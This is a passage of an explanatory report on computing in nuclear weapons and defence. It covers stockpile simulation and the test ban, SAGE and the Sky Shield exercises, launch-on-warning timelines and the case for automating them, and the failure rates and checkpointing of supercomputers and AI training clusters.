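The law requires certification, but how much confidence it takes is a matter of judgement. Deterrence depends on what an enemy believes, and Williams himself told the senators that America's adversaries "have no question about how well our weapons work". An enemy who expects 95 warheads in 100 to explode is unlikely to feel much safer than one who expects 99. The standard for safety is different because even a small chance of an accidental nuclear explosion matters.

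The ban on testing is also less absolute than "cannot" implies. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but never ratified it, and it stopped testing under its own moratorium. In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests to resume. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the following March that the government had not decided what form a test programme would take, and he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters' *State Dept* (2026)). He repeated the American accusation that Russia and China have tested in secret, which both countries deny. In October 2026 the US government had still not made its intentions clear, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

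Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate in May 2026 that there was no technical need for an explosive test, though the president might want one for other reasons. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other states to respond to an American test with their own and catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has data from 1,030 tests and some of the world's best computers, so it has less to learn from another explosion than its rivals do.

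Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, wants nuclear tests for another reason: to learn how an explosion would affect modern electronics. In Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026), he argues that the existing models date from when transistors were thousands of times larger, so nobody knows what would happen to phones, hospitals or weapons, including his own. His worry about outdated models is reasonable, but his remedy is less convincing. He describes rows of pickup trucks and washing machines at almost every test from the 1960s to the early 1990s, but the last American test in the atmosphere was in 1962. An underground explosion can't reproduce the electromagnetic pulse that a burst high above a continent would send across it, and DiNanno said the government had not discussed atmospheric tests, so the tests it might conduct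 would leave much of Luckey's question open.

The claim that keeping warheads reliable requires simulation has had critics for decades. In 1978, when testing was still routine, Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, and the physicists Carson Mark and Richard Garwin wrote to President Carter that the laboratories kept old weapons reliable almost entirely by taking samples apart and inspecting them. If a part had deteriorated, the factory could make another to the original specification. On this view, a warhead that worked in a test will work again if its parts are the same, so nobody has to calculate the explosion. The programme would need good workshops and strict control over changes, but not an exascale computer.

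The laboratories reply that they can't make the parts the same. Suppliers close, materials go out of production, and safety rules forbid old processes. Livermore is refurbishing the W80-4 warhead with manufacturing methods that need fewer environmentally sensitive materials. The W87-1 will be built entirely from newly made parts, using new materials and techniques. Developing and applying the procedures for approving its first plutonium core took more than eight years. Someone has to decide whether each difference matters, and an inspector can't tell from measurements alone how it would affect an explosion.

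This reply succeeds against the pure form of the inspection view, but it is a weaker argument for ever faster machines. The laboratories chose some of the changes themselves, to cut costs, speed up production or add safety features, and each such choice adds to the computing work. The record of certification also weakens the argument. Government experts have regularly confirmed since 1996 that the country has no technical need to test, so they were already confident when their fastest computer was more than a million times slower than El Capitan. The laboratories can answer that the weapons are older now and that the people who learned from real tests are retiring (a physicist who was 30 at the last one is now 64). Both points are true and make some growth in computing reasonable, but they do not show how much is enough. The people who could best judge that are employed by the laboratories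 that receive the machines.

### The W93 and the test ban

Supporters of stewardship think the computers discourage nuclear testing, because a president whose experts can vouch for the weapons has one less reason to test them. Wright's testimony is good evidence for this. The order to resume testing came from the White House, and his department did not supply a technical justification for it.

The same computers also help develop new weapons. The W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, is the first that the United States has begun to develop since the Cold War, and Livermore lists it among El Capitan's tasks. It entered engineering and manufacturing development in 2026 (Seapower, *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development*, 2026) and should reach submarines in the mid-2030s. The NNSA requested $1.1 billion for it in fiscal 2027, up from $807 million the year before (Liang,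 *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, 2026).

People disagree about how new the W93 warhead is. When the government announced it in 2020, officials told Congress that it would use an existing nuclear explosive package and so would need no test, while many outside experts said that a warhead with new nuclear components would need one (Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020)). Both accounts can be right. ExchangeMonitor (2024) describes the design as almost entirely new, except that its explosive package draws on one that the laboratories tested at full yield. *Full ahead for the W93* (Spivey, 2025), written for Los Alamos, says the designers are updating previously tested nuclear components with modern manufacturing and advanced materials. Because the updated components differ slightly from those tested in Nevada, the laboratories rely on simulation and experiments to show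 that the differences are harmless.

Whether this counts as restraint depends on what would have happened without the computers. The Navy might have insisted on the W93 and tested it, in which case the computers prevented a test. Or Congress might have refused to pay for a warhead that needed testing, in which case they made a new weapon possible. The second seems at least as likely, given that the country went nearly thirty years without starting a new warhead. The W93 may also be safer, since experts expect it to use an explosive that is much less likely to detonate in a fire than the one in today's submarine warheads. The test-ban treaty forbids explosions but not new designs, so a state can comply with it fully and still develop new warheads.

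More designs may follow. Liang finds hints of three novel weapons in a $100 million "futures" line of the 2027 budget request, which also includes a $499 million programme meant to deliver new nuclear capabilities faster. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, says the government expects to cut the time needed to design and develop a weapon by a factor of two or three. The more a design differs from those tested before 1992, the less the old test data can confirm about it. If the laboratories propose a nuclear package that isn't derived from a tested design, the government will have to accept a certification based largely on calculation, give up the weapon, or resume explosive testing in Nevada.

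## Automation to gain time in warning and command

Air-defence officers have only until the attacker arrives to act, whereas weapons scientists can wait a week for a simulation of an ageing warhead. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes how American controllers, before automation, worked with slide rules and paper charts and marked flight paths in grease on sheets of Plexiglas. A jet bomber flying at 600 miles an hour covers ten miles a minute, so if a radar report took a hypothetical three minutes to reach the board by telephone, the mark would be thirty miles behind the bomber. The delay would have been longer with a hundred bombers in the air.

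### Why the Air Force built SAGE

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. By the end of 1950 the United States was building a network of 75 radar stations, but some critics reckoned that the defences would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of an attacking bomber force, according to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, an official Air Force history. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in 1953 that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain, and that any defence able to stop 25 per cent was highly capable. He thought that spending much more on defence would bring diminishing returns and take money from the American bomber force, which he considered the real protection. His critics could reply that 75 bombers out of 100 getting through would do far more damage if each carried an atomic bomb.

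In 1951, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using digital computers to manage the radar data. The next year, a study group estimated that existing and planned defences had at best a 20 per cent chance of shooting down a bomber. It hoped an integrated, automatic system would raise this to 60 to 70 per cent, if the expected technical breakthroughs came. The US government hesitated over the cost until the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. That October, the National Security Council approved a package of air-defence improvements that it expected to cost $20 billion over five years. The package included automated data handling.

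The University of Michigan was adapting a British system as a less centralised alternative to MIT's design. It would have left control of the battle with about 25 local centres, compared with fewer than ten in MIT's design. The Air Force's Air Defense Command preferred Michigan's version for use against bombers. In May 1953 the general in charge of development told the command that the Air Force had chosen MIT's, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". MIT's design became SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.

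### What the computer did and what the officers did

SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a direction centre in a blockhouse. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who helped design the system, describe it in *SAGE*. Equipment at each radar site turned echoes into digital messages and sent them to the centre over telephone circuits at 1,300 bits per second. The computer converted the measurements from all the radars into positions on one map, tracked each aircraft from echo to echo, and calculated its speed and direction. It also stored flight plans, weather reports and the state of each airbase. Clerks entered some of this information on punched cards.

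A program of 75,000 instructions did all these jobs at least once a minute, and many of them every few seconds. The computer redrew the screens every two and a half seconds. When an aircraft left the sector, the computer passed its track to the next centre. The computer could also predict where an interceptor would meet a bomber and send steering instructions directly to aircraft and missiles.

More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre. They pointed a light gun at a blip to select it and pressed keys to tell the computer what to do. The computer could compare a track with the expected flight plans, but officers judged whether an aircraft was hostile. If an aircraft had strayed from its flight plan, they tried to reach the pilot by radio and, if that failed, sent up a fighter to look. Officers also decided which weapons to commit. Everett and his co-authors considered these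 the most important tasks left to people. In the terms used earlier for degrees of automation, the SAGE computer informed its operators and sometimes recommended, and it guided a weapon automatically once a person had committed it.

The Army objected to even this much central control. The Air Force wanted SAGE to assign targets to individual anti-aircraft batteries. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the batteries, warned in December 1955 that an enemy would probably jam the radars or cut the communications, and that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to both. General Earle Partridge, the head of continental air defence, answered that the country would never have enough weapons to waste any on uncoordinated fire. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson chose a compromise in June 1956. SAGE would control all the weapons, but its orders to the batteries would pass through the Army's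 own control system, which the Army could keep.

### Late, expensive and built for bombers

Planners hoped to open the first sector on 1 January 1957. In mid-1956 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the master program was nearly a year late, because it had too few programmers and too little time on the prototype computer. The New York sector opened on 26 June 1958. McMullen also records that the early machines had too little memory and could follow about 100 aircraft at once instead of the specified 400. Some officers wanted to wait until engineers had fixed this. Partridge insisted on going ahead, since even a reduced SAGE was far better than plotting aircraft by hand in grease pencil on Plexiglas. By October 1961 the computer at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey was tracking 400.

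The cost is harder to establish. In January 1954 the plan was for 46 direction centres at $1.128 billion. IBM gives about $8 billion as the common estimate for the finished system, which had 27 centres and reached full deployment in 1963. The two figures probably do not cover the same things. By IBM's numbers, the computers made up only about a fifth of the $8 billion, since 56 machines at $30 million each come to $1.68 billion. The telephone bill also startled Congress. The Air Force first expected to pay more than $200 million a year to connect the sites, and reduced the estimate to $148 million after the phone company introduced a bulk rate.

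A more damaging charge is that SAGE was out of date when it opened. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile ten months earlier, in August 1957, and nothing in SAGE could shoot one down. As early as October 1952, General Benjamin Chidlaw, then head of Air Defense Command, had recommended using the ambitious automated system against ballistic missiles and something simpler against bombers. In November 1958 the same command asked for new computers in hardened underground centres because it expected Soviet missiles. The strongest version of the charge is that missiles could destroy the direction centres before the bombers arrived, so SAGE might have failed even to stop bombers, the job it was built for.

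SAGE was not useless in 1958. The Soviet Union had bombers and hardly any long-range missiles ready to fire, and an undefended sky would have made the bombers more dangerous. The charge is stronger against the decision to keep building until 1963, by which time missiles were arriving in numbers. The government kept SAGE running until January 1984, which shows that it was useful for identifying aircraft in peacetime, but not that it could have stopped an attack.

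### What the exercises found

The best evidence of how SAGE performed in battle-like conditions comes from Sky Shield, three exercises held between 1960 and 1962. American and Canadian authorities grounded civil aviation while bombers from the US Strategic Air Command acted as the enemy. In the twelve-hour exercise of October 1961, eight British Vulcan bombers joined them, flying at up to 56,000 feet. Fighters detected only the first Vulcan in the group, and the rest landed in Newfoundland without being intercepted.

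The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) kept the results secret until 1997. Nearly half the low-altitude flights had escaped detection. Of the aircraft that radar initially detected, 40 per cent then evaded tracking by changing formation or altitude. The defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers. The Air National Guard 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961* also gives about 25 per cent for Sky Shield II. SAGE tracked less than a third of the distance flown within radar coverage. NORAD had prepared for advanced electronic jamming, but the bombers dropped chaff, clouds of metal-coated filaments, which confused the system so badly that operators had to go back to tracking by hand, confirming what Mickelsen had said about jamming.

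General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, warned against treating the exercise as a contest. He said that safety rules restricted the flying and that the planners left out nuclear explosions and battle damage. The safety rules may have held back the fighters, but leaving out the explosions must have helped the defence, since a real attack would have destroyed radars and telephone lines. NORAD also acknowledged that real attackers would fly lower, where its radars were weakest.

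With those reservations, a quarter is the level that Vandenberg had called highly capable in 1953. It is also within the range that critics had given for the 1950 radar network, and far below the 60 to 70 per cent that the scientists had hoped for. SAGE was unfinished at the time, and its opponents were friendly crews, some of whom broke the exercise rules by flying lower than authorised. The exercises also alarmed the bomber crews. *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) finds that they exposed weaknesses in Strategic Air Command's tactics and led it to replace high-altitude formations with single bombers flying low. So the defences evidently threatened bombers that flew in the old way, but the attackers could adapt more cheaply than the defenders.

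### A time budget for a thirty-minute flight

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the central United States, and nobody can recall it after launch. Russia's targets include American missiles in fixed underground silos. Launch on warning means firing those missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's weapons land. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned against the practice, gives a minute-by-minute account of how it would work.

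| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket | 1 |
| 1–4 | Warning crews report how confident they are | 3 |
| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and connect advisers | 5 |
| 9–10 | A commander briefs the president on the options | 1 |
| 10–17 | The president decides | 7 |
| 17–20 | Officers check the president's identity and send the order | 3 |
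| 20–22 | Launch crews verify the order and prepare the missiles | 2 |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos | 5 |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | 3 |

The decision therefore gets

30 − (1 + 3 + 5 + 1) − (3 + 2 + 5 + 3) = 7 minutes.

Waiting for radar confirmation can take up most of those seven minutes. A Cold War report for the U.S. Senate describes checking satellites against radars as a fundamental part of the American warning system, because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles. The ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so a president who waits for confirmation until minute 15 has two minutes left to choose.

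The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, reaches a similar result for a hypothetical system designed from scratch. Sensors could predict where the warheads would fall by 15 minutes after launch, leaving 5 to 10 minutes for a decision. The total time to decide could range from 20 minutes to none, depending on the attack. Submarines are the main reason for the lower limit. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could hit Washington in 5 to 10 minutes, while, on Blair's timetable, officers were still briefing the president or trying to reach him.

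Computers can save only part of this time. If software eliminated the warning crews' three minutes, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven. Finding the president and connecting the advisers takes longer than the assessment, and better telephones might help more there than a faster processor. The missiles take five minutes to leave their silos, following a programmed sequence. A machine could save all seven minutes of deliberation only by making the decision itself.

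American officials saw the possibility of launching on warning before they had the means to do it. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House, observed that sensors able to detect a launch would give time to fire American missiles before they were destroyed, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. Radars built soon afterwards gave about fifteen minutes' notice. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine attacks on the silos (National Security Archive, 2019). Under Presidents Carter and Reagan, officials added the option to the nuclear war plan. Depending on this option is more demanding than keeping it available, because a state that depends on launching early loses its silo missiles if the warning, the president or the telephone line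 fails.

### The argument from speed

People who want machines to take on more of this work can argue from four premises:

1. Warning time is short.
2. The response must come before the enemy's weapons land.
3. A machine can judge in time, with an acceptable rate of error.
4. A rival will automate anyway.

If all four are true, a state that waits for people to complete each step risks losing its weapons, or the war, to an opponent that automates some of those steps.

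Automation helps when sensors detect a missile in flight, because warning is then short and a few minutes matter. A government may also have more warning than this, or none. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguishes the detection of an attack in progress from earlier signs that one is coming, such as threats or intelligence reports during a crisis, which could give leaders time to move to an airborne command post. At the other extreme, Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection for their whole flight, so a faster computer would have no data to analyse.

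The second premise is true of defence but mostly false of retaliation. SAGE had to be quick because an interceptor is useless if it takes off after the bomb has fallen. Retaliation can come later if enough weapons survive. American submarines at sea are hard to find, and in Blair's own timetable they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads are already landing on the United States. Bombers begin their attacks 8 to 12 hours after the launch. Much of the planned retaliation would therefore come after impact even if every silo missile were launched in time. The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed nine ways to deal with the vulnerability of land-based missiles, including launching on warning and relying only on bombers and submarines.

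Defenders of a fast response point out that land-based missiles were more accurate than submarine missiles when Congress was considering these options, and could respond faster. They also argue that a state relying on submarines alone could lose its whole nuclear force to one breakthrough in finding them. The Office of Technology Assessment took this risk seriously but noted that the United States, despite great effort, had identified no such threat to its missile submarines. That judgement is 45 years old, and sensors have improved since. Still, an enemy would have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time, whereas the locations of the silos are already known.

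A harder problem is that submarines can survive an attack that leaves no one to command them. If missiles destroyed Washington in the first ten minutes, the surviving crews might wait for an order that never came. A government can prepare for this with airborne command posts and clear rules about who succeeds the president. The Soviet Union responded to the same fear differently, with its Perimeter system. Both countries had to preserve lawful authority after an attack, and firing within seven minutes solves that problem only if the president is alive and reachable.

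Speed is also attractive partly because it costs less. In 1981 the sensors and communications needed to launch under attack would have cost billions of dollars, while other ways of protecting the new MX missile would have cost tens of billions. "Must" in the second premise therefore often means that a government has put weapons where they cannot survive an attack and does not want to pay to move them. This objection seems decisive against using the argument for nuclear retaliation, at least for a state with a secure submarine force, but it is weaker for a state whose few missiles are all in known silos.

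On the third premise, the Office of Technology Assessment was fairly optimistic about the electronics. Sensor faults tend to be random, so one sensor may well report something odd, but two sensors of different kinds are very unlikely to report the same convincing attack by chance. People are better at noticing that something is wrong, but they also make mistakes that resemble a real attack. The study's example was an operator who loads the wrong tape and starts a simulated attack on a live system. The greatest danger was a human mistake of this kind that the machine could not recognise.

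At the other end of the chain of command, Blair says he personally knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. This rests on his word alone, but it is the sort of mistake the study warns of, and a faster system would have left less time to catch it. Computers and people have both caused false warnings. Designers can make a system less likely to react to a false warning, but beyond a certain point this makes it more likely to ignore a real attack.

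It is also hard to say what an acceptable rate of error would be. Sky Shield at least let NORAD count the bombers that SAGE missed. No exercise can reproduce a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train a machine to recognize one using simulations and past alarms. Sensors can show how many missiles are coming and roughly where they will land, but even with perfect tracking, leaders would still need to judge what the enemy intends and whether the best reply is to fire at once.

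The last premise is a prediction about another government, and it gives weaker support for the conclusion than it seems to. If Russia automated its launch decisions, Americans would have more reason to fear a mistake, but they would have the same time to respond, because a Russian missile takes half an hour to arrive whether a general or a computer ordered the launch. The United States could reduce the danger by putting more weapons where they would survive an attack, while copying the Russian system would add a second machine that could make the same kind of mistake.

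Automation by a rival matters much more where each side must respond to the other within seconds, as when drones fight drones or a ship defends itself against a salvo of missiles. A person cannot keep up with an enemy machine that can attack, detect the result and attack again before the person has read the screen. Speed is therefore a strong argument for automating some kinds of conventional combat, but a weak one for automating the nuclear decision, which people usually have in mind when they make the argument.

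### Three newer projects

Most current projects concern conventional war, where the argument for automation is strongest. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System began with Project Maven, launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. It now combines data from many sources, marks possible targets and helps staff decide which weapons to use against them. SAGE did something similar for air defence, but Maven's targets are often on the ground among civilians, where there are no flight plans to help tell them apart.

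Supporters usually praise such a system for its speed, for example by counting how many targets a small staff can process in an hour. That count does not show how many of the targets were real, how many the software missed, or what happens when the enemy uses decoys and jams communications. SAGE also looked impressive until the bombers dropped chaff. A fair test of Maven would use opponents trying to fool it and would compare its errors with those of trained analysts who had more time.

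The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has produced no results to test. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to get drones and robots into use across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's first operational capability. The Pentagon planned to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating such a command requires authority from Congress, though according to the memo the secretary could delegate his existing powers if no legislation passes.

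The command is a headquarters for scattered drone programmes, not, as its name might suggest, a computer that warns of attack or decides when to go to war. Its mission in the memo is about building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Vincent doesn't report how much the drones would do without a person's approval, though that will matter more to the argument from speed than when the headquarters opens.

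Russia's National Defence Management Centre, which opened in Moscow in 2014, gathers reports from all the armed services and gives commanders a shared picture of operations. Russian officials have boasted about the power of its supercomputer, but a speed figure from a defence ministry is weaker evidence than a result on a public test such as Linpack. Even an accurate figure would not show whether the reports were true or whether the computer helped commanders make better decisions.

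Russia's national command centre had been running for more than seven years when Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022. Outsiders can't tell how its computers performed in that campaign, and the failure had many causes, including a plan that assumed little resistance. Gathering reports quickly does not correct a false assumption by leaders. SAGE's designers knew that their computer had to recognise an aircraft that did not match any flight plan, but a national command centre has no similarly simple rule for telling whether a war is going well.

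## Keeping a very large computer running

SAGE had to watch the sky day and night with computers made of vacuum tubes, which burn out much as light bulbs do. The Computer History Museum (2017) counts more than 49,000 tubes in each centre. Suppose that a tube lasts six months on average (an invented figure). A centre would then lose one every

4,380 hours ÷ 49,000 = 0.09 hours,

or about five minutes. A former technician whose memories appear on the website of SMECC, a museum of computing and communications, also recalls a mean time to failure of "a few minutes".

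### Two computers in every centre

Pete Karculias, who repaired SAGE computers at an air base in Washington State in the late 1960s, told SMECC that when both of a centre's computers were running the air-defence program, the active one sent copies of its data to the backup at intervals. Operators could then switch to the backup in a couple of seconds.

The gain from a second machine depends on the availability of each one:

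availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + repair time).

A computer that runs for 19 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair is available 95 per cent of the time. On its own it would be out of service for 438 hours a year, or 18 days. If two such computers fail independently, both are down for

0.05 × 0.05 × 8,760 hours = 22 hours a year.

Making both machines more reliable reduces the pair's downtime twice, once for each machine. If each were available 99 per cent of the time, both would be down at once for only 53 minutes a year. For comparison, *Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (2026) lists the downtime targets of the Uptime Institute, which rates data centres, as 28.8 hours a year for the lowest of four tiers, 22 hours for the next and 0.4 hours for the highest.

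It is hard to say how reliable the real pairs were. History of Information, a reference website, quotes an unnamed source as saying that 99 per cent availability "was not unusual". That means about 88 hours of downtime a year, four times the figure above. Thelen, in *IBM SAGE*, passes on a second-hand account from a field engineer that praises the machines' reliability but gives no number.

If 99 per cent is right, each computer may have been available only 90 per cent of the time, since two computers failing independently would both be down for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the time. Or a single fault may have stopped both at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards assumed to be independent. Karculias describes two possible causes. The units that took in radar data and sent out orders had no duplicates. And if the air conditioning failed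 and nobody could restore it within 60 seconds, the operators had to cut the power, because the magnetic memories would start to melt.

Modern cooling equipment shows how far the simple multiplication can mislead. *Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* assumes that a pump runs for about 50,000 hours between failures, its motor drive for 100,000 and a valve for 200,000, and that each takes eight hours to repair. Water stops flowing if any of the three fails, so their downtimes add up:

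1.4 + 0.7 + 0.35 = about 2.5 hours a year.

If two cooling loops fail independently and either can do the whole job, multiplying the fractions of time each is down gives a total downtime of two and a half seconds a year. That figure is unrealistically low, because a failed cooling tower or a power cut would stop both loops, and such shared faults would account for nearly all the real downtime.

### Finding weak parts early

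SAGE's technicians also tried to replace tubes before they failed. In marginal checking, they lowered the voltage to one group of circuits at a time while a diagnostic program ran. Healthy tubes kept working, and weak ones made errors that the program helped to locate. According to Thelen, engineers also tracked the voltage at which circuits failed, so they could predict failures. They ran these tests only on the standby machine, so a tube that failed did not disrupt air defence.

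Keeping the SAGE computers running took a lot of labour. One technician quoted by SMECC remembers about 60 IBM maintenance staff at each site, covering all hours. Another, who worked on the last SAGE computers in 1983, says something always broke when staff restored power after the annual inspection.

### Why size makes failures frequent

If one part runs for an average time M before it fails, and a job needs N such parts, the first failure comes after roughly M ÷ N. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software that connects AI chips, gives the example of network links that last five years each. In a cluster of 100,000 chips with one link apiece, a link fails every

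43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours,

or 26 minutes. Because the chips keep exchanging results, one broken link can halt all of them.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested the rule on eleven months of records from two clusters at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The clusters had about 24,000 GPUs (graphics processors, here used for AI) between them, eight to a server. The larger one had 6.5 failures per thousand servers per day. A job on 16,384 GPUs would occupy 2,048 servers and so fail

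2,048 × 0.0065 = 13.3 times a day,

or about every 108 minutes. This is a projection, since the largest jobs they observed used about 4,000 GPUs. The measurements are also untidier than the rule. They report a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and about every 10 hours for jobs four times as large, which should have failed four times as often.

A cluster's failure rate depends on more than its size. On the larger cluster it varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per thousand servers per day over the year, as engineers fixed a faulty driver and a few servers developed bad network links. Meta's engineers used 28 days of crashes, repair tickets and removals from service to identify 40 persistently bad servers across the two clusters. Like marginal checking, this found hardware that still worked most of the time. The bad servers on the larger cluster made up 1.2 per cent of its servers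 but affected 13 per cent of its daily jobs. Acting on these findings cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14 per cent to 4 per cent.

Estimates of the time between failures on today's largest training jobs differ. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs at Meta, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues call their figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. The 18 minutes almost exactly matches what the older rate of 6.5 interruptions per thousand servers per day predicts. But they also report a rate of only 2.3 on a newer job with 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, again assuming eight GPUs per server, a job on 100,000 GPUs would run for about 50 minutes between failures. So 18 minutes may be pessimistic, though a cluster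 spread over several buildings could also have problems that a smaller one doesn't.

Scientific supercomputers seem to fail less often for their size. Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, use logs from Frontier, an exascale machine for open science at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. They estimate 0.00002 failures per node for each hour of use. For a job on all 9,408 nodes, the mean time between failures is

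1 ÷ (9,408 × 0.00002) = 5.3 hours.

That is about half a failure a day per thousand nodes, well below Meta's rates, although Meta also counts software faults and maintenance. If El Capitan's 11,136 nodes failed at Frontier's rate, a weapons simulation using all of them would be interrupted every four and a half hours. El Capitan's chips are newer, so its true rate may differ. *Aurora* (2025) reports that failure rates on Aurora, the exascale machine at Argonne near Chicago, are in line with those of large AI clusters. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026) describes losing a node as an unavoidable risk even in speed tests that last a few hours.

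### How often to save

A program that saves checkpoints too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too rarely loses a lot of work in each crash. Let S be the time a save takes, M the mean time between failures and T the time between saves. Saving uses up a share S ÷ T of the machine's time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it wastes T ÷ 2 once in every M. The total share lost is about

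S ÷ T + T ÷ 2M.

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

best interval: T = √(2 × S × M)
share of time lost: √(2 × S ÷ M).

For the job on 16,384 GPUs, M is 108 minutes, and Kokolis and colleagues assume that a save takes five minutes. The best interval is then √1,080, or about 33 minutes, and the job loses about 30 per cent of its time. If a save takes half a minute, the best interval falls to about 10 minutes and the loss to about 10 per cent. A restart of 5 to 20 minutes after each failure would take up a further 5 to 19 per cent of the job's time, so engineers have good reason to shorten restarts too.

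Bigger jobs often take longer to save, because all their nodes send data to the same storage. Graziani and colleagues assume that each Frontier node saves 200 gigabytes and that the storage accepts 6,000 gigabytes a second. A job on 2,000 nodes then takes 67 seconds to save and fails about once every 25 hours. Its best interval between saves is roughly an hour, and it loses about 4 per cent of its time. A job on the whole machine takes more than five minutes to save and fails every 5.3 hours. The best interval is still about an hour, but the loss rises to 18 per cent. Graziani and colleagues therefore recommend that future machines save to storage inside each node, or use separate hardware that moves the data out while the calculation continues.

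One study modelled 331,640 jobs that ran on Frontier in 2024. It found that 95.7 per cent of the machine's time would go to useful work if every user saved at the best interval, compared with 91.4 per cent without any precautionary saves. The difference is small because most of the jobs were too short or too small to encounter a failure. A laboratory that wants the whole machine for one long simulation can't count on avoiding failures. Saving at an interval five times too long or too short reduces efficiency by only about 5 per cent. The study didn't record how often users saved or how many jobs failed, so 95.7 per cent is an estimate of what good practice could achieve.

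Ordinary checkpointing becomes very wasteful at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to speed it up. If failures come every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves only 8 minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time. Keeping a few spare GPUs ready shortened the delay because the system no longer had to look for a replacement.

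Meta also divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others carry on training. The group then copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins. In a trial on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on productive work to 80 per cent. The method works because a training step can do without a small part of its data. A fluid simulation needs every block of the fluid, so after a failure it has to go back to the last checkpoint.

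### Wrong results without an alarm

The failures described so far stop the job or at least set off an alarm. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result and keeps running without any warning. Memory usually has some protection from extra check bits, which show when a stored bit has flipped. *From Detection to Recovery* cites figures from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which memory errors of this kind made up 38.9 per cent of failures. A mistake in the arithmetic itself is harder to detect. Checkpoints do not fix it, because the program saves the wrong number along with the right ones and reloads it at every restart.

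On Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults, including silent corruption, caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a two-trillion-weight model suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Testing the model eventually reveals an error that large, but it might miss a small one.

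To find the faulty servers, Salpekar and colleagues ran the same short piece of training, on the same data, on many servers and compared the saved results. Any server whose results differed was suspect. But healthy servers also normally produce slightly different results. Floating-point numbers are rounded after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions, and fast programs let that order vary. Meta's engineers first had to switch off several speed improvements to make the results repeatable.

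Aurora's operators similarly run programs whose output should match bit for bit, mostly while nodes are idle or under maintenance, and they run a random selection of these tests before each job. The tests will catch a chip that errs often but will probably miss one that errs once a month. Kokolis and colleagues say that users of Meta's research clusters rarely complained about silent corruption, but this is weak evidence that it was rare, since users can't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

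Scientists can protect an important simulation by running it twice on different nodes, which takes twice the computing resources. Officers in a warning centre could compare two computers in the same way, but they would need a third to tell which one was wrong if the results differed.

### When a restart comes too late

A ten-minute restart is expensive in AI training, but during a missile attack it would last longer than the seven minutes the president has to decide. A standby computer that takes over in two seconds avoids nearly all of that delay. The *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* (1957) had the theme "Computers with deadlines to meet", and SAGE was one of them. A veteran quoted in *Stories about SAGE* recalls that the program took longer to complete each cycle as data piled up, and that the system began to discard data when a cycle reached 15 seconds. Switching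 to the standby would not have helped, because it would have taken over the same load.

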